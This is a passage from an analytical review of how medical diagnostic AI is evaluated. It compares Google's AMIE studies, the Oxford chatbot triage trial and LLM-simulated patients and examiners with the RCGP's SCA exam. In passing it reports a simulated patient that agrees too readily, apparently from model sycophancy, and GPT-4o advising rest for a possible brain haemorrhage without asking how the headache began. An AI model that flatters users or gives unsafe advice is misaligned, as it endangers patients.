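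AMIE was built on PaLM 2, a general Google model from 2023, and was trained further on medical exam questions, transcripts of real consultations in the United States, and many simulated ones. In the simulations, AMIE played the doctor, the patient and a critic who knew the diagnosis and told the doctor how to improve. Before each reply to a patient, AMIE summarises what it knows, lists possible diagnoses and notes what information is missing. It then drafts a response and revises it to improve accuracy and empathy and reduce repetition.

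Ten of the physicians worked in Canada and ten in India, with a median of seven years' experience after training. Each simulated patient had two text-chat consultations of up to 20 minutes, one with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order (a crossover design). The actors did not know which was which, and AMIE and the physicians had instructions not to reveal whether they were human.

After each consultation, AMIE or the physician filled in a questionnaire with three to ten diagnoses in order of likelihood, along with proposed tests, treatment and follow-up. Specialists then rated both the transcript and the questionnaire. The later of the two versions had more cases and more raters.

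| | Preprint (2024) | *Nature* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios from India | 75 | 75 |
| Scenarios from Canada | 60 | 70 |
| Scenarios from the UK | 14 | 14 |
| Total scenarios | 149 | 159 |
| Specialists rating each case | 1 | 3 |
| Specialists' measures on which AMIE did significantly better | 28 of 32 | 30 of 32 |
| Actors' measures on which AMIE did significantly better | 24 of 26 | 25 of 26 |

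The physicians did not do significantly better on any measure. In the *Nature* version, the specialists found no significant difference between AMIE and the physicians in how often they made things up, or in whether they correctly judged that a patient needed a video or face-to-face appointment. The rise from 28 measures to 30 does not necessarily mean that AMIE improved, because more ratings make a real difference easier to detect.

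AMIE was also better at diagnosis. Tu and colleagues graph the accuracies rather than listing percentages, but the difference was significant for top-1 accuracy (p = 0.0017) and top-3 accuracy (p = 0.0002). The physicians listed 5.4 conditions on average and AMIE generally listed ten. The longer list gave AMIE an advantage when any position counted, but not on the top-3 measure, because everyone had to name at least three. A diagnosis counted as correct if the specialists thought it closely related to the reference diagnosis. In the preprint, AMIE kept its lead even when only exact matches counted.

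In the preprint, AMIE's lead was statistically significant for the 67 patients played in Canada but not for the 82 played in India, although it was ahead in both places.

#### British rating scales

Much of the marking scheme came from the UK. The specialists used items from PACES, the clinical exam for hospital doctors, to rate, for example, how systematically the doctor asked about medicines and family history. The actors completed the General Medical Council's patient questionnaire, which doctors use to collect feedback when they renew their licence. It asks, for example, whether the doctor listened and put the patient at ease. Both groups also used items from a review of good practice in communicating with patients.

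*Human-Computer Interaction*, a literature review, gives percentages for some of the preprint's ratings. AMIE received the most favourable rating for clarity in 60% of consultations and the physicians in 18%. For addressing the patient's concerns, the figures were 53% and 12%. The gap was much smaller for using appropriate language, with favourable ratings in 98% of AMIE's consultations and 90% of the physicians'.

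The 32 measures overlap, so the 30 wins are not independent. Specialists rated the same explanation for accuracy, clarity, structure, completeness and professionalism, and a specialist who liked it would probably mark it up on all five. The psychometricians who criticise the SCA make the same objection to treating three grades from one consultation as independent. The individual comparisons are still valid, but the number of cases is a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the number of measures.

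### Better questions or better inference

AMIE may have diagnosed more accurately than the physicians because it asked better questions or because it made better use of the answers. To find out which, Tu and colleagues gave AMIE the transcripts of the physicians' consultations and had it produce a new list of diagnoses from each. An automated grader compared these lists with the reference diagnoses.

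| | AMIE made the diagnosis | Physician made the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE asked the questions | Higher accuracy | Not tested |
| Physician asked the questions | About the same | Lower accuracy |

AMIE was about as accurate with transcripts of its own consultations as with transcripts of the physicians', so asking its own questions gave it no detectable advantage. When both worked from the physicians' transcripts, AMIE was significantly more accurate than the physicians. Tu and colleagues conclude that AMIE was about as good as the physicians at obtaining information and better at interpreting it.

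The evidence that AMIE interpreted the answers better than the physicians is fairly strong, though the physicians may have put less effort into the questionnaire than a program does. The evidence that it questioned patients equally well is weaker, because it rests on the absence of a significant difference and on grades from another language model. In the preprint, AMIE's lead over the physicians was significant in the automated grades only when three or more diagnoses were counted, but in the specialists' grades it was significant for the first diagnosis too. Asking physicians to diagnose from AMIE's transcripts would have tested the remaining combination of questioner and diagnostician and given a second check on the quality of AMIE's questions.

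The cases may also have made it easy to get the important facts, even with poor questions. AMIE's top-3 accuracy levelled off within the first ten turns of a conversation, whoever asked the questions, which suggests that the actors revealed those facts early. For example, in a published pair of consultations, the patient is a 45-year-old woman who had chest pain two hours earlier, and the reference diagnosis is angina or a minor type of heart attack. When AMIE asked what the pain felt like, the actor described pressure in the centre of the chest, then added that it had spread down her left arm and had gone after 20 minutes.

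Both AMIE and the physician ranked a heart problem first. The physician took the better history and learned, for example, that the woman had felt sick and that walking made the pain worse while rest relieved it, which are useful pointers to angina. AMIE asked about neither, but its advice was safer and clearer. It explained what might be wrong, told her to seek immediate assessment and described the tests she would probably have. The physician told her to go to an emergency room "should your pain recur", which is poor advice for someone who may have just had a heart attack. A single pair of consultations proves little about how AMIE compares with physicians in general.

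AMIE did no better with the physicians' conversations than with its own, whereas the weakest models in Hx2Dx did much better when given a stronger model's conversations. Two differences could explain this. AMIE had practised taking histories, unlike a general-purpose model, and its patients were people who volunteered information rather than a program instructed to answer briefly. The study cannot separate these explanations. It also doesn't measure a gathering loss for AMIE, because nobody gave AMIE the scenarios in full.

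### What may have favoured AMIE

Doctors use messages for repeat prescriptions and test results, but they rarely take a history by text chat, where they can't hear or see the patient. The physicians had two practice sessions, whereas AMIE had trained on thousands of typed consultations. Tu and colleagues accept that the physicians might have done better with proper training, and say the results do not represent ordinary telemedicine. They defend the format on the grounds that people already talk to language models by text. That is a good reason to test AMIE this way, but it does not make the physicians' scores a fair measure of how well they consult.

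AMIE's replies were also much longer and more structured than the physicians'. Readers may take length as a sign of time and care, and according to the preprint, it may have influenced the specialists. The difference in style also weakened the blinding, since a rater who had seen a few pairs could probably guess which was AMIE. Researchers could test the effect of length on the ratings by cutting AMIE's replies to the length of the physicians' and having new specialists rate them. Length is a less convincing explanation for the diagnostic result, particularly top-1 accuracy.

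AMIE's training shared some aims with the marking. Its critic assessed practice conversations for empathy and professionalism, and the team checked its progress on four of the PACES measures. Preparing AMIE this way was not cheating, but the physicians had not prepared for the assessment.

#### How realistic the patients were

The actors were medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners with OSCE experience. They knew what information a doctor needs and, according to the preprint, may have described symptoms with more structure and detail than patients usually do. In Gilbert's study, a doctor played the patients. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* raises a similar concern about testing software with vignettes, because patients may describe their complaints less reliably and more ambiguously than a tester with a written case.

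Clear answers help both doctors and software, so they do not necessarily bias a comparison, but they may help software more if doctors are better at sorting out a muddled story. In a separate simulation with a language model as the patient, AMIE handled many different personalities but diagnosed less accurately when the patient had poor English. Tu and colleagues did not test physicians in that simulation, so it is not known whether the physicians' accuracy would have fallen as much.

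Nearly all the patients were ill. Only ten scenarios mainly described people with no new diagnosis, such as a patient whose constipation had resolved. AMIE did better than the physicians on these too, but ten cases are too few to establish a difference. Much of general practice is ruling disease out, and a program that always lists ten possible diseases could cause a lot of unnecessary testing. The specialists rated AMIE better than the physicians at avoiding inappropriate tests, but most of the patients in those cases were ill.

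### How close this comes to the SCA

An SCA candidate would recognise the AMIE study as a relative of the exam, but several differences affect what a good score means.

| | AMIE study | SCA |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Typed chat | Video, with some audio-only cases |
| Time | Up to 20 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Patients | Medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners | Professional role-players |
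| Cases | 159, nearly all with a disease to find, and none from paediatrics or psychiatry | 12 per candidate, including prescribing, end-of-life care and professional dilemmas |
| Diagnosis | Written list after the consultation | Part of the grade for data gathering |
| Management | Rated from the transcript and a written plan | Graded on what the candidate says and does with the patient |
| Markers | Three specialists per case, using 32 measures | One GP examiner per case, grading three domains |
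| Standard | Better or worse than 20 physicians | A pass mark |

Speaking instead of typing changes the task most. The real consultations in AMIE's training data took place face to face and averaged about 150 turns, while its simulated text consultations averaged 21. A spoken consultation has more interruptions, partial answers and changes of subject, and an SCA candidate can hear hesitation or see that someone is close to tears. Speech is also faster than typing, so the longer time limit in the AMIE study did not necessarily let the physicians discuss more.

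AMIE's long replies would be a liability in the SCA, where the candidate has to negotiate a plan with the patient within a 12-minute consultation. A spoken explanation several paragraphs long would use up that time and give the patient little chance to object. In the AMIE study, part of the management plan went into a form that the patient never saw. Specialists rated AMIE higher than the physicians at involving patients in decisions, but the separate form meant that AMIE could score well on treatment without persuading the patient to accept the plan.

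This matters because clinical management carries more weight in the SCA than either of the other domains. Google's later paper, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, describes a study in which each actor had three text consultations with AMIE and three with a physician, usually about two days apart. New information emerged between visits, so AMIE and the physicians had to adapt their plans. This tests management better than a single conversation does. A GP would often see such a patient again, although the SCA has no second visit.

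None of AMIE's scenarios came from the MRCGP. The 14 from the UK were sample cases for PACES, an exam in hospital medicine. A count of favourable ratings also cannot be converted into an SCA result, because the College sets the pass mark from examiners' judgements of real candidates on the same cases.

In a direct test, SCA examiners would mark a program's consultations alongside those of candidates who had seen the same role-player. The audio-only cases would be the easiest to start with, because the program would need only a voice. Examiners would probably still recognise the program, so the blinding would be imperfect.

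### Language models as patients and examiners

Actors and examiners are expensive, and the AMIE study needed 318 consultations for 159 cases. In *AI-Simulated Clinical Consultations*, Saggar, Dimitrova and colleagues (2025) at the University of Leeds looked at whether a language model could do both jobs. GPT-3.5 played the patient or parent, the doctor and the examiner in four paediatric OSCE stations designed for fourth-year medical students. Three consultant paediatricians and three patient volunteers assessed the conversations.

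#### The simulated patient

The six assessors each judged the patient in all four stations, making 24 judgements in total. They agreed that the patient expressed emotion well in 21 judgements, that it was authentic in 16, and that it was faithful to its role in 15. The consultants were more critical than the volunteers, and agreed that it was authentic in 6 of 12 judgements, compared with 10 of 12 for the volunteers.

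The simulated patient's main fault was that it talked too readily. In one station, a teenage girl who had harmed herself was gently asked what had happened, and she described the argument with her boyfriend, the break-up, the razor blade and her regret in a single answer. A real teenager might say almost nothing until she trusted the doctor, and earning that trust is much of what the station tests. In a benchmark, a patient like this would understate how much worse a diagnostic AI does when it has to ask for information instead of receiving the full case.

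The consultants also found that the simulated patient was too easily persuaded. Saggar and colleagues think this may be because language models tend to agree with whoever they are talking to. The problem matters in a station about a mother who fears that the MMR vaccine causes autism. The model playing the doctor answered her with journal names and exact numbers of children. The consultants thought this was unnecessary jargon, yet two of the three gave the model a very good pass. A more stubborn mother might have exposed the weakness.

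GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and newer models may play patients better. The strict script in Hx2Dx shows that instructions can stop a simulated patient from volunteering too much, but a patient who answers every question briefly and truthfully is not realistic either. Researchers could check a simulated patient by having the same doctors consult it and a human actor on the same script, then comparing which facts the doctors obtained. That check may be enough for a benchmark that measures only diagnosis, but marks for empathy or shared decisions also depend on whether the patient resists, gets upset or misunderstands in a believable way.

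#### The automated examiner

The consultants and the model gave the simulated doctor these overall grades:

| Examiner | MMR vaccine | Meningitis | Self-harm | Heart murmur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant 1 | Very good pass | Borderline | Borderline | Clear pass |
| Consultant 2 | Very good pass | Borderline | Clear pass | Clear pass |
| Consultant 3 | Clear pass | Clear fail | Clear fail | Clear pass |
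| GPT-3.5 | Clear pass | Borderline | Clear fail | Borderline |

The consultants' three grades for the self-harm station ranged from clear pass to clear fail. The simulated doctor had not asked about drugs or sexual relationships, which are standard parts of a history from a teenager.

On the detailed items for each station, the average kappa was 0.39 between the model and a consultant and 0.33 between two consultants. This version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses. The model therefore agreed with the consultants about as well as they agreed with each other, but the consultants' agreement with each other was low. On the overall grades, the model matched a consultant exactly in 4 of 12 comparisons, and two consultants matched in 5 of 12. Four conversations are too few to establish a difference between these figures.

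How strictly the model marked also depended on its instructions. It marked very leniently until Saggar and colleagues told it to be strict, and then it gave the heart murmur station a lower grade than any of the consultants did. In an exam with a pass mark, such an instruction could change who passes.

Tu and colleagues at Google tested automated marking on a larger set of conversations by having AMIE score the preprint's transcripts on four PACES measures, including empathy and how well the doctor dealt with the patient's concerns. For each case, they checked whether AMIE ranked its own consultation and the physician's in the same order as a specialist did. On 139 pairs that two specialists had rated, AMIE's ranking matched the first specialist's about as often as the second specialist's did.

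That is encouraging for comparing two versions of a program, which was one of the team's uses for it. It is weaker support for comparing AMIE with doctors. The specialists usually preferred AMIE, so a marker that always chose AMIE would often agree with them, regardless of what the replies said. AMIE was also marking its own replies, and whatever leads it to write long, orderly replies may also lead it to rate them highly.

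Ranking two consultations correctly is easier than deciding whether either is good enough to pass. A marker that graded every candidate one grade too high would still rank them correctly, but it would pass people who should fail. Before relying on an automated examiner to decide who passes, a researcher would need to compare its grades with those of several human examiners on consultations near the pass mark, including some that are long and polite but wrong.

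## Results with real patients and members of the public

Two studies published in 2026 came closer to ordinary use than simulated consultations, in which actors know what is wrong with the patient they are playing and nobody's health depends on the outcome. In Boston, patients described their own symptoms to AMIE before seeing a clinician. In the UK, members of the public used chatbots to decide what to do about a written case.

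### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Between April and November 2025, 100 adults at a large primary care practice chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) reported the results in March in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. *The Lancet* later published a peer-reviewed version, which Schaekermann (2026) announced in October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the work.

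The version of AMIE in the actor studies had extra medical training, but this one was a general model, Gemini 2.5, working from detailed instructions. It took a history, summarised it for the patient to correct, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. A physician watched every chat and could stop it if the patient seemed to be in danger or distress, but this was never necessary. Supervisors spoke up on three occasions, once because AMIE had placed a past operation in the future. (According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), supervisors corrected or supplemented up to six chats.) With only 100 chats and no stops, the true rate of stops could still be about 3%.

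Eight weeks after the appointment, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's suggestions read each patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. Two of them then checked whether AMIE's list included that diagnosis or a very close match. Two patients had missed their appointments, which left 98. The intervals in the table use Wilson's method.

| Final diagnosis on AMIE's list | Patients | Share | 95% interval |
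|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55 | 56% | 46–66% |
| In the top 3 | 73 | 75% | 65–82% |
| Anywhere (up to 7 conditions) | 88 | 90% | 82–94% |

These are good results for a program that could not examine anyone or read their records. The final diagnosis is a weak standard, though, because a test confirmed it in only 46 patients. For the other 52 it rested on a clinician's judgement, and the clinic had arranged for the clinician to receive AMIE's list before the appointment. If the clinician adopted one of AMIE's suggestions, that suggestion counted as correct even if it was wrong. AMIE was somewhat more accurate in those 52 patients, as you would expect if this had inflated its score, but the difference was not significant, and illnesses that need no tests may be easier to recognise.

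#### The comparison with clinicians

Eight physicians, three per case, also rated AMIE's diagnoses and management plans against those of the clinicians who saw the patients. Most of the clinicians were doctors, some still in training, and nurse practitioners were due to see 12 of the 100 patients. The raters found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnosis lists (p = 0.6) or in the appropriateness (p = 0.1) and safety (p = 1.0) of the plans. They rated the clinicians' plans more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004).

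Because the study had only one arm, every clinician was meant to receive AMIE's transcript and summary. Clinicians returned 60 surveys. In 44 of them, they reported having read this material, and in 25 of those 44 they said AMIE had definitely or probably changed what they did. The raters were comparing AMIE with clinicians who had often had its help, as well as the patient's records and a chance to examine the patient. The clinicians might have produced worse lists without the transcript. Any suggestions they borrowed from AMIE would also make the two lists more alike, and a real difference harder to detect. A trial that withheld the transcript from a randomly chosen half of the clinicians would measure both effects.

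The researchers cut the two lists for each patient to the same length so that raters could not identify AMIE by its longer lists. This made the comparison fairer, but raters mostly judged a shortened version of what AMIE had told the patient. The blinding was only partly successful. Raters guessed which output was AMIE's in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

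#### From actors to patients

AMIE diagnosed more accurately than the doctors in the studies with actors, but only matched them in the clinic. This doesn't necessarily mean that AMIE did worse with real patients, because the clinicians were no longer confined to typing and had far more information. The earlier result was a fair guide to whether AMIE could take a usable history and suggest sensible diagnoses, but a poor one to whether it would outperform clinicians working in their usual way.

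Physicians who read the transcripts rated AMIE's conversations highly, as physicians had in the earlier studies with actors. Patients gave AMIE lower marks for empathy and for dealing with their concerns than these physicians did, and lower than actors had given in the earlier studies. Fewer than half of the patients thought that it seemed honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential. Actors have little reason to worry about confidentiality because the medical history they give is not their own.

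### The Oxford trial

AMIE's patients had a clinician to see afterwards, but many people who consult a chatbot have to decide for themselves whether to see one. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested how well people make that decision. The trial was published in *Nature Medicine*, and the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes it as the largest user study of its kind.

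Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-level scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain each scenario. From August to October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults and randomly assigned them to one of four arms. In three arms, participants used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. In the control arm, they used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the NHS website. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per arm.

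Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. The conditions they named counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list. The researchers also gave each model the full scenario text and asked it the same questions directly.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone: named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
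| In conversation: mentioned a relevant condition | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone: right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People using the chatbots did much worse than the chatbots alone, naming a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and choosing the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group was just as good at choosing the level of care, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45–2.13), which means it named one in less than 48% of cases. Participants in all four arms tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

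The models' own advice on the level of care was mediocre even with the full text, so better conversations alone would not have made it reliable. On naming conditions, the scores the models got when working alone may be slightly inflated. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that listed four or five would have had more chances to match. That could explain some of the 60-point gap, but hardly most of it.

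### Where the conversations failed

A person using a chatbot can end up with the wrong answer because they left out a symptom, because the chatbot didn't ask about it, or because the chatbot gave the right answer and they didn't use it. The trial's figures distinguish the third cause from the other two fairly well. Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in 94.9% of the models' answers to the full text, 68.6% of conversations and less than 34.5% of participants' final answers. The rate fell by about 26 points between the full-text answers and the conversations, and by at least 34 more between the conversations and the final answers.

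The chatbots' answers contributed to the second loss. They named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants put in their answers, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions. Top-3 accuracy would count a chatbot as successful if it mentioned the right condition alongside two wrong ones, even though this gives the user little help unless the chatbot makes clear which matters most.

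It is harder to tell how much of the loss before the chatbot's answer reached the screen was due to the person and how much to the chatbot. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those the participant never added any more symptoms. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

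Two participants given the subarachnoid haemorrhage scenario sent GPT-4o similar descriptions of a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency, but the different replies were partly justified because only one of the two had said that the headache came on suddenly, a classic warning sign of this kind of bleeding. The worse fault was that GPT-4o recommended rest without first asking how the headache had started, an omission for which an RCGP examiner would mark a candidate down.

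An extra arm, in which GPs questioned the same participants by text, would show how much of the missing information a skilled interviewer could have obtained. Without one, the best evidence about questioning comes from comparing differently designed chatbots. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), another Google study, made this comparison. To prepare for a medical appointment, 802 US adults held 866 conversations with either a chatbot that had minimal instructions or an agent that gathered the clinical background and helped them to draw up questions. Both ran on the same model. Clinicians who did not know which was which rated the agent significantly higher, as did the patients. The study shows that a model can be more useful to patients without knowing any more medicine, although it did not test diagnosis.

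AMIE also led its conversations, which may be one reason it got so much information from its patients. But further questions did not always help. In the chats that ended with the right diagnosis, AMIE's working list of diagnoses was usually better from the first exchange and kept improving. In the others, the list did not improve, although AMIE became more confident.

#### Comparing the two designs

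| | AMIE clinic study | Oxford trial |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | The patient's own | Written scenario |
| Who directs the conversation | AMIE | The participant |
| Answer that counts | AMIE's list | The participant's final answer |
| Who decides what to do next | A clinician | The participant |
| Comparison | Clinicians who could read AMIE's transcript | A randomised group without a chatbot |
| Reference answer | Medical records after eight weeks | Doctors' answers for the scenario |

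AMIE's 90% and the Oxford participants' 34.5% therefore measure different things. The closest Oxford equivalent to AMIE's figure is the 68.6% of conversations in which the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition. The clinic study cannot show whether AMIE's patients understood its suggestions well enough to act on them without help, because they did not have to do so.

The Oxford participants had no symptoms, so they may have forgotten details that a real patient would probably remember, such as where gallstones hurt. They also had little at stake, with a fee of £2.25. Both could make the chatbots look worse than they would in real use. On the other hand, a real patient has no tidy written account to consult, and may be frightened or in pain.

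### Exam questions and simulated users as predictors

Bean and colleagues checked whether exam questions would have predicted their results. From MedQA, a widely used set of questions from medical licensing exams, they took 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios. For each scenario, they compared each model's score on the related questions with the results of the people who had used that model. The model's score was higher in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing the level of care. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated.

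This is strong evidence that exam scores overstate how well people do with a chatbot, but weaker evidence that the two are unrelated. Some scenarios had very few matching questions. Tinnitus had six, so a single question changes its score by 17 points, and noise on that scale would hide a modest correlation. The trial also tested only three models, too few to show whether a much better exam score would lead to better results for users. One reason for doubt is that Llama 3 named relevant conditions most often when given the full text and Command R+ least often, but Command R+ did best in conversation, though by a margin that could be chance.

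The researchers then replaced the participants with the language model GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. It consulted each of the three chatbots ten times per scenario. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of the 300 conversations and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, both well above the human results. But their choices of care level varied far too little compared with people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten choices were right or all ten were wrong.

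Simulated users were also poor at showing which scenarios people would find difficult. On the level of care, a ten-point rise in their score went with a rise of only two to three points in the human score, depending on the chatbot, rather than the ten points expected of a perfect guide. On naming conditions, the two scores were unrelated. A benchmark with a simulated patient can still show whether a program asks good questions of someone who answers them properly, but it provides little evidence about people who leave things out or ignore the program's answer.

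#### Newer models

All three chatbots in the Oxford trial date from 2024, and language models have improved a lot since. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with the models of late 2026. Better models would probably give better advice on the level of care, and might ask for missing information more often. But people might not act on the advice, and Bean and colleagues leave open the possibility that better models will only widen the gap between how well a model performs alone and how well it performs with a user.

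In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), experts assessed conversations between widely used models and online participants acting out health scenarios. They found weaknesses in the models' sensitivity and in how they structured consultations, which became clearer as conversations got longer. The study did not compare the models with doctors. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that some apparent failures of consumer health chatbots come from the way researchers pose the case. A repeat of the Oxford trial would therefore need to keep the original scenarios and scoring so that any change in the results could be attributed to the models.

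### Doctors on paper and in practice

Researchers asked the same question about doctors long before they tested chatbots. *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (Peabody et al., 2000) measured the care that 20 doctors gave at two US primary care clinics. Trained actors visited unannounced, posing as ordinary patients, and recorded what the doctor did. The researchers also scored the doctors' notes from those visits and had the doctors work through written vignettes of the same eight cases. Each score is the share of recommended steps the doctor carried out. UCSF (2004) reported a larger study by the same group at four sites.

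| | 2000 study | 2004 study |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced actors | 76.2% | 73% |
| Vignettes | 71.0% | 68% |
| Medical records | 65.6% | 63% |

On average, what doctors wrote about a case was close to what they did with a patient. The vignettes also scored history-taking and examination, which makes them more like a question-by-question test than an AKT item, so they would not support a claim about a multiple-choice score.

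Matching averages do not show that vignettes identify the better doctors. If one doctor scored 80% on paper and 60% in the clinic while a colleague did the reverse, both methods would average 70%. In *The Agreement Between Virtual Patient and Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessments*, Zeng, Cai and colleagues (2022) compared clinicians' performance in 146 unannounced visits by actors in seven Chinese cities with the same clinicians' performance on the same cases in an interactive computer program. The concordance coefficient, which is 1 if every clinician gets identical scores from both methods, was 0.37 for history-taking, 0.27 for physical examination, 0.22 for treatment and −0.03 for choosing tests. For diagnosis, the weighted kappa, another measure of agreement, was 0.32.

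Zeng and colleagues attribute this partly to a "know-do" gap, meaning that clinicians do not do everything they know they should. On the computer they performed 34% of the recommended examination steps, compared with 11% with the actor. But the low agreement is also partly due to the test itself. The program displayed every possible examination, so clinicians only had to recognise the right ones, much as answer options help an exam candidate. They had to search for each history question by keyword, and on these they did slightly worse on the computer than with the actor (13% against 19%). Only 80 of the 268 clinicians visited took the computer test, and most of those did only one or two cases, which makes individual scores unreliable.

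Vignettes also cover less than practice does. *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes* notes that researchers had validated vignettes for tasks such as screening and diagnosis, but not for complex management.

Software should have less of a know-do gap, because a program does not get tired or run late. It is less certain how the person using it will behave, and studies of doctors cannot settle that. Peabody also found that doctors' notes scored about ten points lower than the actors' reports of the same visits, because doctors do not write down everything they do. This matters for the AMIE clinic study, where the Boston researchers took the clinicians' diagnoses and plans from the notes, while AMIE's were complete. That may have made the clinicians look worse than they were.

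### What a scripted case leaves out

Even the Boston study covered only part of the range of patients a GP sees. Patients had to have a single complaint, and clinic staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose complaint concerned mental health. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer. About half were under 50, whereas people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits.

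Two patients entered the study despite these rules. The clinic had recorded a different complaint for each, but during the chat one wanted to discuss a matter related to pregnancy and the other a mental health problem. The researchers removed them from the study. A GP would have had to notice that the patient's real problem was not the stated one, and then deal with it. The RCGP's examiners look for this skill, but a benchmark that supplies a reliable presenting complaint cannot test it.

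Patients in general practice often bring several problems to one appointment, and one illness or its treatment can disguise another. Breathlessness in a patient with heart failure, asthma and a new prescription may have more than one cause, in which case there is no single reference diagnosis to put first on a list. The Boston supervisors noticed that older patients needed longer chats, partly because of their long medication lists and complicated histories. A study of younger patients with one complaint each will tend to overstate how well a program performs on older patients with complex histories.

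A GP can also wait to see how symptoms develop. If a cough is probably viral, the GP can explain what would be worrying and ask the patient to come back in three weeks if it has not gone. One of the two Boston patients who missed an appointment had already recovered. Vignettes require an answer on the day, so they give a program no credit for knowing when to wait. AMIE saw each patient only once and received no information about what happened afterwards.

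Serious disease is also much rarer in general practice than in test sets. At least two of the ten Oxford scenarios, subarachnoid haemorrhage and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), were immediately life-threatening. Suppose a program raises the alarm for 90% of patients with a dangerous cause of headache and for 10% of other patients with headache.

| | Test set | General practice (invented figures) |
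|---|---|---|
| Patients with headache | 100 | 1,000 |
| Dangerous cause | 50 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 45 | 9 |
| False alarms | 5 | 99 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 90% | 8% |

The program is equally accurate in both settings, but in the surgery eleven of every twelve patients it sends to hospital do not need to go. A program that sent no one to hospital would be 99% accurate there but would miss all ten dangerous cases. Accuracy on a test set therefore cannot show whether a program is too cautious or not cautious enough for general practice.

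Studies of real patients have the opposite weakness of including too few rare emergencies. If 1% of headaches have a dangerous cause, a clinic would have to enrol about 5,000 people with headaches to see 50 such cases. The Boston study had 98 patients, with complaints of every kind. Written cases remain the practical way to test whether a program recognises a rare emergency, but false alarms have to be counted in patients who were not selected for being ill.
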